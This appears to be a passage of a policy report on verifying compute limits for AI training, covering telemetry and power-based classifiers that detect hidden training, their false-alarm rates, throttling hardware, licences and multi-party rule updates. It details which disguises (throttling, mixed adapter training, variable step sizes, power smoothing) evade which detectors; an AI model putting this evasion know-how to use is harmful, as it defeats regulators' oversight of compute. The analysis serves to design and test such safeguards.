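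When many chips train one model, they all compute at the same time and then all exchange updates, so the whole facility's power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model based on published measurements, in which computing takes up 55–80% of each cycle and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. Text generation has no such steady rhythm because the service keeps adding and removing requests.

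A snapshot of a chip's activity is not enough to tell training and inference apart. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested 286 difficult non-training setups on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was in the same range as training. Classifiers therefore rely heavily on how the readings change over time.

### Readings from the chip itself

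Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings from each chip once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models. Of these, 867 were training runs (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree makes a series of simple comparisons, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount, and then votes. Using 30-second windows, the forest was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Accuracy alone makes the task look easier than it is, because a program that always answered "training" would have been right for 62% of the runs.

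The forest also worked on new chip models if the researchers had fitted it to a wide enough range of hardware. When they fitted it to eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, it was at least 99% accurate on undisguised work. Forests fitted to a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and refitting the classifier. Once a disguise was in the fitting data, the classifier always detected it. A regulator would be more worried about new disguises, so they also tested the classifier on each kind of disguise after leaving that kind out of the fitting data.

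| Kind of disguise, left out of the fitting data | Training detected |
|---|---|
| Changing how heavily the chip works | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other programs | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 87–100% |
| Combining several methods on one chip | 98–100% |
| Spreading training over several chips | 99.6–100% |
| Using knowledge of the classifier | 43–87% |

The high detection rates for several chips are encouraging because frontier training needs thousands of chips. Chips that train together also have to exchange data, which gives the classifier more evidence. But the largest machine in the study had eight GPUs, and none of the four multi-chip disguises used knowledge of the classifier.

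All these results hold only if the readings are genuine. On current chips, the owner's software could return false readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari's method would need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signatures on the readings, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. A guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure could provide all three.

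An independent power meter would also help. The researchers compared the GPU's own power readings with those from a smart plug for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. The rest of the computer drew 68–80 watts during ordinary work, but 180–230 watts under some disguises, which kept the main processor busy. The GPU's readings did not show this increase.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* assumes that neither the GPU nor its host computer is trustworthy. An outside challenger sends the GPU puzzles and times the answers, which arrive later if the chip is busy with something else. In another test, the challenger places 60 GB of random data in an H100's memory and requests calculations on it at unpredictable times. If the data has moved to the host's slower memory, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. A model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the data out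 of the chip's memory, which caused a detectable delay.

These tests don't rely on trustworthy counters, but they measure whether a chip is occupied, not whether it is training. The researchers tried them alongside inference and gave no error rates. The puzzles also slow permitted work, and the memory test uses most of the chip's memory. The tests seem most useful for checking chips that the operator has declared idle.

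### Whether energy gives training away

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physical constraints give the monitor an advantage over an operator trying to hide training. Training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference because it includes a backward pass. An operator can move this extra energy use around but can't eliminate it without giving up training.

This is roughly right for each token, but a power meter measures energy, not tokens. A data centre that could run a model on 3 million tokens per second could train the same model on 1 million tokens per second with about the same number of operations, and therefore roughly the same power. The operator would not have to slow training down to match the power used for inference, since 1 million tokens per second is already the facility's full training speed. The energy total would look wrong only to someone who had checked how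 many tokens the facility really served, for example through declared records and sampled recomputation.

The energy per operation also varies, so Kimpson and colleagues, in their earlier study of total energy, could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of declared capacity. Inspectors could reduce this figure to 34% by repeating the declared work on their own chips, but only if they knew the clock speed of the original run. Otherwise, it would stay at about 100%.

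Rahman and Tajdari's design relies less on energy than their argument implies. In the version they propose for deployment, the part that separates training from inference doesn't use average power, memory use or clock speed, partly because an operator could imitate them. The pattern of power over time is better evidence.

### A probe on each chip

Gargiulo and Kulp measured this pattern in much finer detail. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times per second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Sampling 256 times more slowly lowered the accuracy only to about 95%, so a regulator might not need such a fast probe.

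They also recorded four kinds of disguised training and measured how much each slowed training. The table gives 95% intervals for detection per five-second recording and the range of speed losses for four models.

| Kind of disguise | Detected by a forest fitted to ordinary work | Detected after adding the other three disguises | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the weight update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
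| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing adapter training with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

Training an adapter changes few weights, so each update is short. The researchers added a rule that looks for a single update instead of averaging over the whole recording, which raised detection of the last disguise to 98–100%. They set the rule's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on their own recordings, but it did cause some on recordings they had held back.

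A test by Kimpson shows that these accuracy figures, including the 97%, are a poor guide to performance in other conditions. Kimpson applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published forests to new recordings from an H200, made with a slower recorder and a much smaller model. The forest fitted to disguises flagged every five-second window in which the model was processing a prompt, which is permitted inference. The forest fitted only to ordinary work flagged 2.4% of those windows, but completely missed a training run hidden alongside inference.

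### Recognising permitted work instead

In Kimpson's alternative, inspectors record the work that the operator has declared and fit a detector to those recordings alone, so they don't need any examples of training. The detector, an isolation forest, splits the recorded data at random values. A window of telemetry that differs from the rest takes fewer splits to separate, so it gets a higher score. The inspectors use separate recordings of declared work to set the score above which a window is flagged.

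On 23.4 hours of recordings, this method flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows of text generation and 0.1% of windows when the chip was idle. When run as a continuous monitor, it raised an alarm if it flagged three out of five consecutive windows. It detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson hid between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

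One false alarm per 8.8 hours on each chip would mean about 11,000 per hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips. The true rate could be quite different. The test included less than half an hour of text generation, so Kimpson could only show that the rate during text generation was probably below 6.3 false alarms per hour.

The method depends on complete and honest recordings of declared work. If the inspectors forget to record a declared workload, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly while that work runs, which makes the mistake obvious. But in one test, Kimpson fitted the detector to text generation alone and set the threshold using both text generation and idle time. The detector treated the idle windows as unusual, which raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden periods and raised no false alarms that might have revealed the mistake.

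A dishonest operator could also contaminate the recordings. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold, the detector completely missed one disguised run. It still flagged over 99% of ordinary training, so testing it with ordinary training would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors therefore need to control what runs during the recordings and test the detector with work that resembles likely disguises. They also need to record on several days, because a detector using recordings from a single day wrongly flagged an average of 29% of text generation on other days.

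An alarm from this detector means the chip is doing something undeclared, which may not be training. During undeclared non-AI work, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It therefore suits a rule that permits only approved programs, but would be hard to apply to a cloud company whose customers run whatever they like. Kimpson tested one 168-million-parameter model on one chip, and did not include the mixed adapter training that was hardest for other classifiers to detect.

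### A meter for the whole facility

A probe on every chip would be a large project for inspectors, whereas a data centre has only a few main power cables. The facility study by Kimpson and colleagues looks for the once-a-second rhythm of training in the total power. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or one slow component holds up the rest, so the method follows it over time:

1. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
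2. In each frame, it measures the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. The contrast of a frequency is the logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame.
3. It searches for the best path, which has one frequency in each frame.
4. It flags the five-minute window if the best path scores above a threshold.

The score of a path is

(total contrast along the path − total number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames.

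A training rhythm gives a high score because its contrast stays high and its frequency changes slowly. In inference, the strongest frequency jumps around, so a path either loses contrast or is penalized for taking many steps. The researchers set the threshold at about 0.91, which only 1% of simulated windows without a large training run exceeded. One example of inference scored 0.73.

In simulations of operators who weren't hiding anything, the method detected at least 96% of training windows with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter must take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to about 32%.

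The researchers then assumed the operator knew the method and its threshold. They tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the method detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each training step. It didn't slow the chips down, but the model learned less from each operation. The table compares two forms of this disguise at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day-long run.

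| | Larger steps on average | Same average step |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra compute for the same loss | 267% | 93% |

The disguise that was harder to detect therefore also added less overhead. After the researchers tuned its training settings, the overhead fell to 81%. Of the 200 simulated runs with this disguise, 26 escaped detection for a day, and the test would probably never have caught 25 of those.

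A state breaking a treaty might still accept using almost twice as much computing. On 100,000 H100s at full speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 22 days instead of 12. The overhead estimate is also uncertain, because it comes from a model with only 30 million parameters.

The power traces came from a simulation. Its training part follows published measurements, but its inference part is a custom model that has not been checked against real traces. The method also assumes synchronous training, in which all the chips keep the same rhythm. In low-communication training, each group of chips could keep its own rhythm, which would replace one strong signal with several weaker ones. Batteries or other power-smoothing equipment could hide the rhythm completely, and operators may install such equipment anyway to protect the grid. Inspectors would then need a meter between that equipment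 and the chips.

Other work with a regular rhythm can look like training. In a separate test, the researchers gave several classifiers simulated loads that included inference requests arriving in a regular cycle and a chip's power-control loop. Every classifier mistook at least 97% of these traces for training. Evaluating a model on a large batch of questions might produce a similar rhythm.

### How many flags would be right

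With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, a compliant facility would get about three false flags a day. To judge a whole run, Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows. For each window, they calculate p, the share of simulated windows without a large training run that score at least as high. They convert this to

e = 1 ÷ (2√p),

and multiply the values of e from successive windows. A suspicious window with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while a typical one with p = 0.5 reduces it by about 30%. The test flags the run when the product exceeds 1,000.

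For a compliant facility, the average value of e is 1. If the windows are also independent, a standard theorem limits the chance of the product exceeding 1,000 to at most 1 in 1,000, however long the inspectors watch. In the simulations, the test flagged 3 of 2,000 compliant facilities in a day, which is consistent with that limit.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false flags if violations are rare. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 facilities, 10 of which are hiding training. The table shows what would happen if the rates from two of the studies applied once to each facility.

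| | 98.9% detection, 3.06% false alarms | 87% detection, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden training flagged, out of 10 | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| Compliant facilities flagged, out of 990 | 30.3 | 1.0 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 90% |
| The same share if only one facility is hiding training | 3% | 47% |

The test that misses more violators is far more useful here because most of its flags are correct. When 25% of flags are correct, a regulator that halted every flagged facility would halt three compliant facilities for every violator.

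These are illustrative rates per facility, not results from the studies. Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06% false-positive rate applies to a 30-second window on one chip. A chip has 2,880 such windows a day, so that rate would produce about 88 false flags daily. The 87% and 0.1% come from simulated day-long runs disguised to defeat the method.

The false-alarm rate also depends on how long the test runs. During a day of compliant operation, the product normally shrinks almost to zero, and a training run that began the next day would first have to reverse that entire decline. Inspectors would therefore have to restart the test regularly, and each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. With daily restarts, 990 compliant facilities would produce about one false flag per day, or 360 a year.

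Requiring flags on several days would remove most false alarms if they happened at random. But a facility that runs the same batch of inference every night might be flagged every night. More observation would not correct that mistake, so somebody would have to find out what the facility was running.

### What a proof about a classifier covers

Suppose a guarantee processor runs one of these classifiers as its policy code. Let f be the function that the fitting process produced, for example a forest of 400 trees with all its thresholds. As before, r stands for the readings and P(r) for the decision of the policy code. An engineer can prove that the code computes this function correctly:

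for every r, P(r) = f(r).

Such a proof rules out programming errors, such as reading a tree's branches in the wrong order, but it doesn't show whether f is a good classifier. The monitor that missed all 188 hidden periods could have been proved correct in this sense, because its code would have correctly applied a threshold that was too high.

An engineer may also be able to prove that small changes in the readings don't change the answer. For a given reading r and a small distance ε:

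for every r′ within ε of r, f(r′) = f(r).

Because a decision forest only compares readings with fixed numbers, software can often check that sensor noise below ε can't change the forest's answer for a particular reading r. This can't be proved for every reading, because some lie right next to the boundary between "training" and "not training".

This boundary can be fragile. In Kimpson's version of a conventional classifier, the threshold-setting method produced a threshold of zero, so if the first stage had classified a window as AI work, a single vote for "training" among the second stage's 500 trees was enough to flag it.

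Stability also offers little protection against disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, which changes the readings far more than sensor noise does. An ε large enough to cover such changes would probably cover permitted work as well.

The regulator wants to know something else: if f reports no training, then no training took place. In the notation used earlier, where w is what happens in the world and obs(w) is the readings it produces, the statement is:

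for every w that can occur, if f(obs(w)) = "no training", then w contains no training.

Nobody can prove this from the code, because the code doesn't define "training". The function f was fitted only to examples that people had labelled, and it summarises what those examples had in common. A proof would require a complete description of every way to train a model and of the readings each would produce.

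For some rules, no f makes the statement true. Kimpson's detector flagged every window of a training run that discarded each update and so produced no trained model. If the readings are the same whether the updates are kept or discarded, no classifier can give the right answer in both cases.

The facility study's limit on false alarms can be only partly proved. The theorem is certain, and an engineer could prove that the code follows its procedure. But the limit applies to a real facility only if the facility's permitted work resembles the simulated work used to calculate p and its windows are close to independent. Inspectors would have to check both assumptions by measurement.

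### Secret and published classifiers

An operator who knows the classifier can evade it more easily. In Rahman and Tajdari's last round, disguises designed with this knowledge escaped the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After the researchers refitted it to some of these disguises, it detected the kinds they had left out only 43–87% of the time. They compare this round to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier.

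The classifier would be hard to keep secret on a chip that the operator owns. If the guarantee processor restricts the chip whenever the classifier flags a program as training, the operator learns the classifier's result for every program it runs. It could alter a training program until the classifier no longer flagged it, without reading the classifier's code. A system that only reports to inspectors would reveal less, especially if the inspectors waited before responding.

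Keeping the classifier secret would also give up one of the main advantages of a guarantee processor, a public design that outsiders can check. Under a treaty, a state would have little reason to accept a secret program from a rival that could shut down its data centres. Outside researchers also couldn't look for weaknesses in the program. Rahman and Tajdari released their classifier and invited others to try to defeat it, and Kimpson could test Gargiulo and Kulp's forests only because they had published them.

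It seems better to publish the classifier and judge it by how well it detects operators who know how it works. By that standard, the facility meter's 87% per day is more informative than the chip classifier's 98.2% accuracy, although the 87% comes from a simulation. Inspectors could still keep secret some details that are easy to change, such as when they will test the monitor and with which known training runs.

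## Acting on a violation and updating the rule

After a classifier flags a data centre, the policy code needs a rule for choosing how a guarantee processor responds. Halting the chips at once makes sense if the finding is certain, but it is a very expensive mistake if the flag is wrong. The processor can also respond in milder ways.

### Matching the response to the evidence

| Response | Finding that would justify it | Cost of a mistake | What a violator can still do |
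|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Any unusual reading | Storage | Continue at full speed |
| Refuse a certificate | Records that are missing or don't match | The owner can't prove compliance | Finish the run and use the model privately |
| Ask for more evidence | A statistical flag | Staff time and some loss of privacy | Continue until the deadline |
| Slow the chips | Repeated flags that the owner hasn't explained | Part of the chips' time | Finish the run later |
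| Halt the chips | An exact condition, such as a count at the cap without a licence | All of the chips' time | Move the work to other chips |

Davidad suggests giving certificate refusals more force by having the hardware encrypt the weights of any training run above a certain size. The developer could extract the weights only after the model passed the required evaluations. A mistaken refusal would then delay the model's release without interrupting its training.

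An exact condition justifies a halt because it involves no statistical guess, but the count behind it can still be too high, for example when two teams share a scoring program. The processor should therefore let the developer save the weights in encrypted form before the chips stop, so that a mistaken halt only delays the run.

For statistical findings, small error rates add up quickly. Suppose a test has a 0.1% chance each day of wrongly flagging a compliant facility, and every flag halts the chips. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful halt in a year is

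1 − 0.999^365 ≈ 31%.

To bring that down to 1%, the daily rate would have to fall to about 0.003%. If the 0.1% applied to each chip instead of each facility, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 100 wrongful halts a day, or one every 14 minutes. Chips in a conventional training run wait for one another, so each halt could stop the whole run. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, an idle cluster of that size costs $4.8 million a day.

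Whether a halt is worth that risk depends on the harm it prevents. Let p be the probability that a flagged facility is breaking the rule, C the cost of a wrongful halt and H the harm from letting a violation continue. Halting is better than doing nothing if

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

If only 25% of flags are correct, a halt is justified when the harm, H, is more than three times the cost of a wrongful halt. If 90% are correct, H has to exceed just a ninth of that cost. Regulators will rarely have a good estimate of H, but they can at least state the value their rule assumes.

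One test can also trigger several responses at different thresholds. The facility power meter multiplies the evidence from successive five-minute windows, and in a compliant facility the chance that the product ever exceeds a threshold c is at most 1/c. With a daily restart, the thresholds could work like this:

| Threshold | Response | Highest false-alarm rate per day | Over a year at that rate |
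|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Ask for evidence | 5% | About 18 false requests |
| 1,000 | Slow the chips | 0.1% | 31% chance of at least one wrongful slowdown |
| 100,000 | Halt the chips | 0.001% | 0.4% chance of at least one wrongful halt |

These limits depend on how well the test is calibrated. The highest threshold also takes the longest to reach, so some violators would face only a slowdown.

US law might not allow an automatic halt. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft chip bill that would prohibit any feature that could disable a chip's functions without due process. The bill would put off slowdowns and telemetry until after a feasibility study.

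### Slowing the chips

If chips lose a share s of their speed, the remaining work takes 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as long. A 20% cut adds a quarter to the time, a 50% cut doubles it and an 80% cut multiplies it by five. The owner's loss grows in proportion to s, so a wrongful 80% cut costs four-fifths as much as a wrongful halt of the same length. A cut small enough to cost the owner little therefore delays the work only slightly.

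Deep cuts to chip speed can still be useful near the end of a run. Suppose a suspicious run on 100,000 H100s has 10^25 operations left. At full speed it would finish in 28 hours, but an 80% cut would stretch that to almost six days, which might be long enough for inspectors to visit.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Princeton engineers simulated several ways to slow an Nvidia A100 and selected four. All four restrict the chip's access to data and leave its arithmetic circuits alone. Three act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the chip's cores share, and the fourth acts on a smaller memory inside each core. The table shows how much speed the chip loses at the strongest setting, which cuts the resource to an eighth or multiplies the delay by eight.

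| Control | Loss when the model reads a prompt | Loss when it writes an answer | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Less access to each core's memory | 63% | 17% | None |

A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one binary digit. An A100 has about 54 billion transistors, so even 10,680 flip-flops are a negligible addition.

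The two kinds of work respond differently because they use data differently. When a model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens together and reuses the same data, which a small cache can't hold. When it writes an answer, it has little other arithmetic to do while it waits for data, so delays slow it more. A processor that applied the wrong control would barely slow the chip.

In the prompt-reading simulations, speed settled at its new level within about 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. The study gives the longest time as about 50 milliseconds, but 80,000 cycles at the A100's 1,410 MHz take about 57 microseconds. Checking the signature on the order to slow down would probably take longer than slowing down.

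The engineers also tried the controls on six programs for tasks such as scientific computing and graphics, which generally lost much less speed than the AI workloads. One physics simulation was an exception because it relied heavily on the memory inside each core. Switching off whole cores, however, slowed nearly everything.

The AI tests covered only inference. The same controls would probably slow training too, because it multiplies large matrices, as prompt reading does, but the study did not simulate a backward pass or a weight update. The study also argues, without testing this, that rewriting the software for a smaller cache would recover little speed, because the programs it used already adapt to the hardware.

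Slowing a chip does not enforce a compute cap. At a fifth of their normal speed, 100,000 H100s would still reach 10^26 operations in 58 days. An owner with spare chips could also add them to the run to make up for the lost speed.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia's Ethereum limiter is a precedent for slowing one kind of work on a general-purpose chip. Nvidia introduced it in February 2021 on the RTX 3060, a gaming card. The card's driver detected features of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about half, while games still ran at full speed. Nvidia said owners would be unable to remove the limit because the driver, the card's firmware and the chip authenticated one another.

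Less than three weeks later, Nvidia accidentally removed the limit in some configurations by releasing a test driver that contained internal development code. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it. Authentication didn't prevent this because the driver came from Nvidia. Cards shipped from mid-May needed a newer driver with an updated limit, while earlier cards could keep using the faulty one.

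By May 2022, mining software could restore full speed on most of the cards Nvidia had limited. That October, an official driver removed the limit, about 20 months after Nvidia introduced it.

Detecting Ethereum mining was much easier than enforcing a training ban would be, because miners all had to run the same algorithm, whereas developers can change how they train. Even so, a single company's mistake disabled the limiter. Requiring several parties to sign each update would make such a mistake less likely, and chips that rejected old versions would have reduced the damage.

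A manufacturer could also build the limit into the chip's design. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) shows how export rules could specify gaming chips whose architecture makes them poor at AI work. A driver could not remove such a limit, but the manufacturer also could not tighten it later with an update.

### Who can change the rule

Petrie and Aarne propose that a guarantee processor accept an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. With five parties and k = 4, no party can impose a rule alone, and any two parties can block a rule. An attacker would have to steal four signing keys to forge an update. But if two parties lost their keys, nobody could update the chips again.

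Different changes could need different levels of approval. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a number within an agreed range. An update could also change who votes on later updates. Davidad thinks this would let a scheme begin with one or a few governments and become more international without new hardware.

In *Part III*, a companion report on international agreements, Aarne and Petrie (2025) favour a small group of major states or blocs that must all sign. This protects each member from rules aimed at it alone. It also lets the member most willing to accept risk decide how strict the rules can be.

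If the states vote instead, a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block an update by itself. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few, because the others would still have the k votes they need.)

### Making owners install the update

A chip's owner can decline to install a signed update. If the processor only issues certificates, this hardly matters, because each certificate can state which version of the rule it covers. If the processor instead enforces a restriction, Petrie and Aarne would require the chip to have a current operating licence. Each licence has an expiry date and a minimum version number, and the processor stops the accelerator if the licence expires or the installed version is below the minimum. Owners can deliver licences by any route, so the chips don't need an internet connection.

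Aarne and Petrie would give each version of the rules an expiry date, perhaps a month after release at first and three months once the software is stable. If the approvers couldn't agree on a new version, every chip would lock when the current version expired. Some of the approvers, such as a majority, could extend the current version, so that no single approver could threaten to let the chips lock.

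Extensions create another loophole. After everyone has agreed to a stricter rule, a few approvers could secretly extend the old one and keep using it in their own data centres. Chips could report which version they are running, but an owner could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers its signatures and will not sign conflicting versions, but they leave the details to future research.

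One option for operating licences is to accept a signature from any one of the major states. No state could then shut down another's chips unless all the others agreed. But a state that broke the treaty could keep licensing its own chips.

Expiry dates also require a reliable clock. If an attacker made the clock run 10% slow, a 90-day licence would last 100 days. The processor could count clock cycles instead, but Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner could then save up licensed time by leaving chips unused. If the count advanced only while the chip was running, a 90-day licence would last almost a year on a chip that ran a quarter of the time. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a partial remedy.

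### Short and long licences

Davidad wants authorities to be able to update policies "every 10 minutes maybe", so they can respond to an AI catastrophe. Sending out new rules that often would be fairly easy, but an owner who disagreed with one could disconnect the chips from the source of updates and keep running them under the old rule until their licences expired. A new rule can therefore bind an unwilling owner within ten minutes only if licences last no longer than that.

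The table shows what this would mean for 100,000 H100s running at full speed if one renewal in 10,000 failed and each failure stopped the cluster.

| Licence period | Renewals per year | Most operations possible under the old rule | Expected stops per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 52,560 | 6 × 10^22 | 5 |
| 1 day | 365 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 0.04 |
| 30 days | 12 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 0.001 |
| 90 days | 4 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 0.0004 |

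With a 90-day licence, an owner could complete several runs of 10^26 operations before a new cap took effect. A one-day licence prevents that and rarely causes a stop, so it seems reasonable for the largest clusters. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs 100 days to do the work that 100,000 do in one day, so it could have a much longer licence, provided it really works alone.

Frequent renewals are a burden for sites that keep their chips offline for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so model weights could not leave by the same path.

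Operators would still have reason to fear a system that can stop their business in ten minutes. Davidad also wants restrictions to follow openly disclosed policies, so that owners can be confident the authorities have no secret way to shut them down. But if a new policy took effect ten minutes after publication, an operator would have no time to object and might not finish saving its work.

One compromise would be to agree on a few emergency measures in advance, such as an 80% slowdown for at most 72 hours. The fast channel could switch on only those measures, and any other change would go through the ordinary process. Engineers could then prove the code for each measure correct before anyone needed it.

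### A fallback that nobody can revoke

Owners may also want a guarantee that no future rule can make their chips useless. Petrie and Aarne describe a fallback version that nobody can revoke, though it slows the accelerator. Aarne and Petrie compare the guarantee to a bill of rights. A chip in a small cluster with a slow outside link could always run any program, and any chip could always run certain models that the authorities had once approved as safe.

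This would make a disagreement between approvers less serious, since an expired rule would no longer lock every chip. But the fallback has to be generous enough to matter to owners, but not so generous that it undermines the rules. Any fixed allowance would also become more permissive each year as algorithms improve. And if someone found a security flaw in the fallback, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation. Aarne and Petrie consider the fallback too difficult for early versions of the hardware.

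The parties could also limit future rules directly. Under a ratchet, rules could only become more permissive, and Aarne and Petrie point out that making updates voluntary would be enough to achieve this. A ratchet could suit a scheme that began with a near-total ban and added exceptions, but not a compute cap, which the regulator will probably need to lower.

### What has to be proved again

An update can invalidate a proof, a set of measurements, or both.

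| Change | Proof about the code | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| A new cap within an agreed range | Still valid, if it covers the whole range | Decide what happens to runs in progress |
| Synthetic data now counts toward the total | New specification and new proof | Repeat the test cases; check that old and new versions work together |
| A refitted classifier | Still valid, if it covers every classifier of that form | Measure all the error rates again |
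| A new generation of chips | Repeat any part that relies on the old hardware | Recalibrate counters and classifiers |

To avoid a new proof for every new number, engineers can prove the code for all permitted values at once. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers, such as the cap and the safety margin below it. As before, r stands for the readings, P for the policy code's decision and S for the specification. The proof establishes:

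for every permitted θ and every r, S_θ(r, P_θ(r)).

When the approvers choose a new value, the processor only has to check that it is within the permitted range. The range might allow caps from 10^24 to 10^27 and require the margin to be smaller than the cap. Changes within this range could need only the smaller majority. The range should not be so wide that the smaller majority could stop most large training runs by changing one number.

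A proof for each fixed value of the cap does not cover a change to the cap during a run. Like an expiring licence, a lower cap can make an invariant false even if the chip has done nothing new. For example, a job that has performed 4 × 10^25 operations would exceed the limit as soon as the approvers lowered the cap from 10^26 to 10^25. The solution is again to check the condition in force before each batch. The approvers still have to decide whether a run that began lawfully may finish.

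Changing the logic takes more work. If synthetic data starts to count, the processors need new information about where the training text came from, and the engineers need a new specification. While owners install the update, some chips will use the old counting method and others the new one, so a proof that assumes identical code on every chip won't apply. The engineers could prove that the two versions can safely exchange counts, or the new version could reject data from chips that still use the old one.

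If the rule uses a classifier, engineers can write code that reads the thresholds as data, and prove that it correctly evaluates every decision forest up to a certain size. That proof still holds after engineers refit the forest. Any proof that small changes in the readings don't alter the result applies only to the old forest, so software has to repeat it for the new one. The error rates measured for the old forest no longer apply either.

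Measuring a new classifier's error rates could take a long time. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% per facility per day, inspectors need about 3,000 facility-days without a false alarm, such as 100 facilities for 30 days. For a rate below 0.001%, they would need about 300,000, such as 1,000 facilities for 300 days. A regulator could send out a new classifier in ten minutes, but should use it only to log events or request evidence until the new measurements are complete.

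### An acceptance checklist

Someone judging a proposed rule could ask its sponsors these questions. Until they can answer all of them, the rule should only log events.

1. Which operations count toward the limit? The answer should cover synthetic data, discarded runs and low-precision arithmetic.
2. Which written examples must the rule allow, and which must it stop? People who want to defeat the rule should have contributed some of them.
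3. Can the processor block the exact event that would break the rule?
4. Does the verdict stay the same if a developer divides the work among more jobs, chips, sites or customers?
5. Which assumptions does the proof make about the readings and the hardware, and who checks each one?
6. How much work could a developer do on chips that the rule doesn't cover?
7. What is the false-alarm rate, per window, per run or per day, and how many wrongful halts a year does it imply across all the chips?
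8. How often does the test catch operators who know how it works, and what does the disguise cost them?
9. Which response follows each kind of finding, how quickly can an owner appeal, and do the saved weights survive a halt?
10. Who can sign an update, how many parties can block one, and what happens if they lose their keys?
11. How much computing could an owner do under the old rule before an update takes effect?
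12. What happens to the chips if the clock fails, a licence arrives late or the approvers can't agree?
13. Does the proof cover every permitted value, changes during a run and clusters with mixed versions?
14. How much does the rule cost a developer who complies with it?
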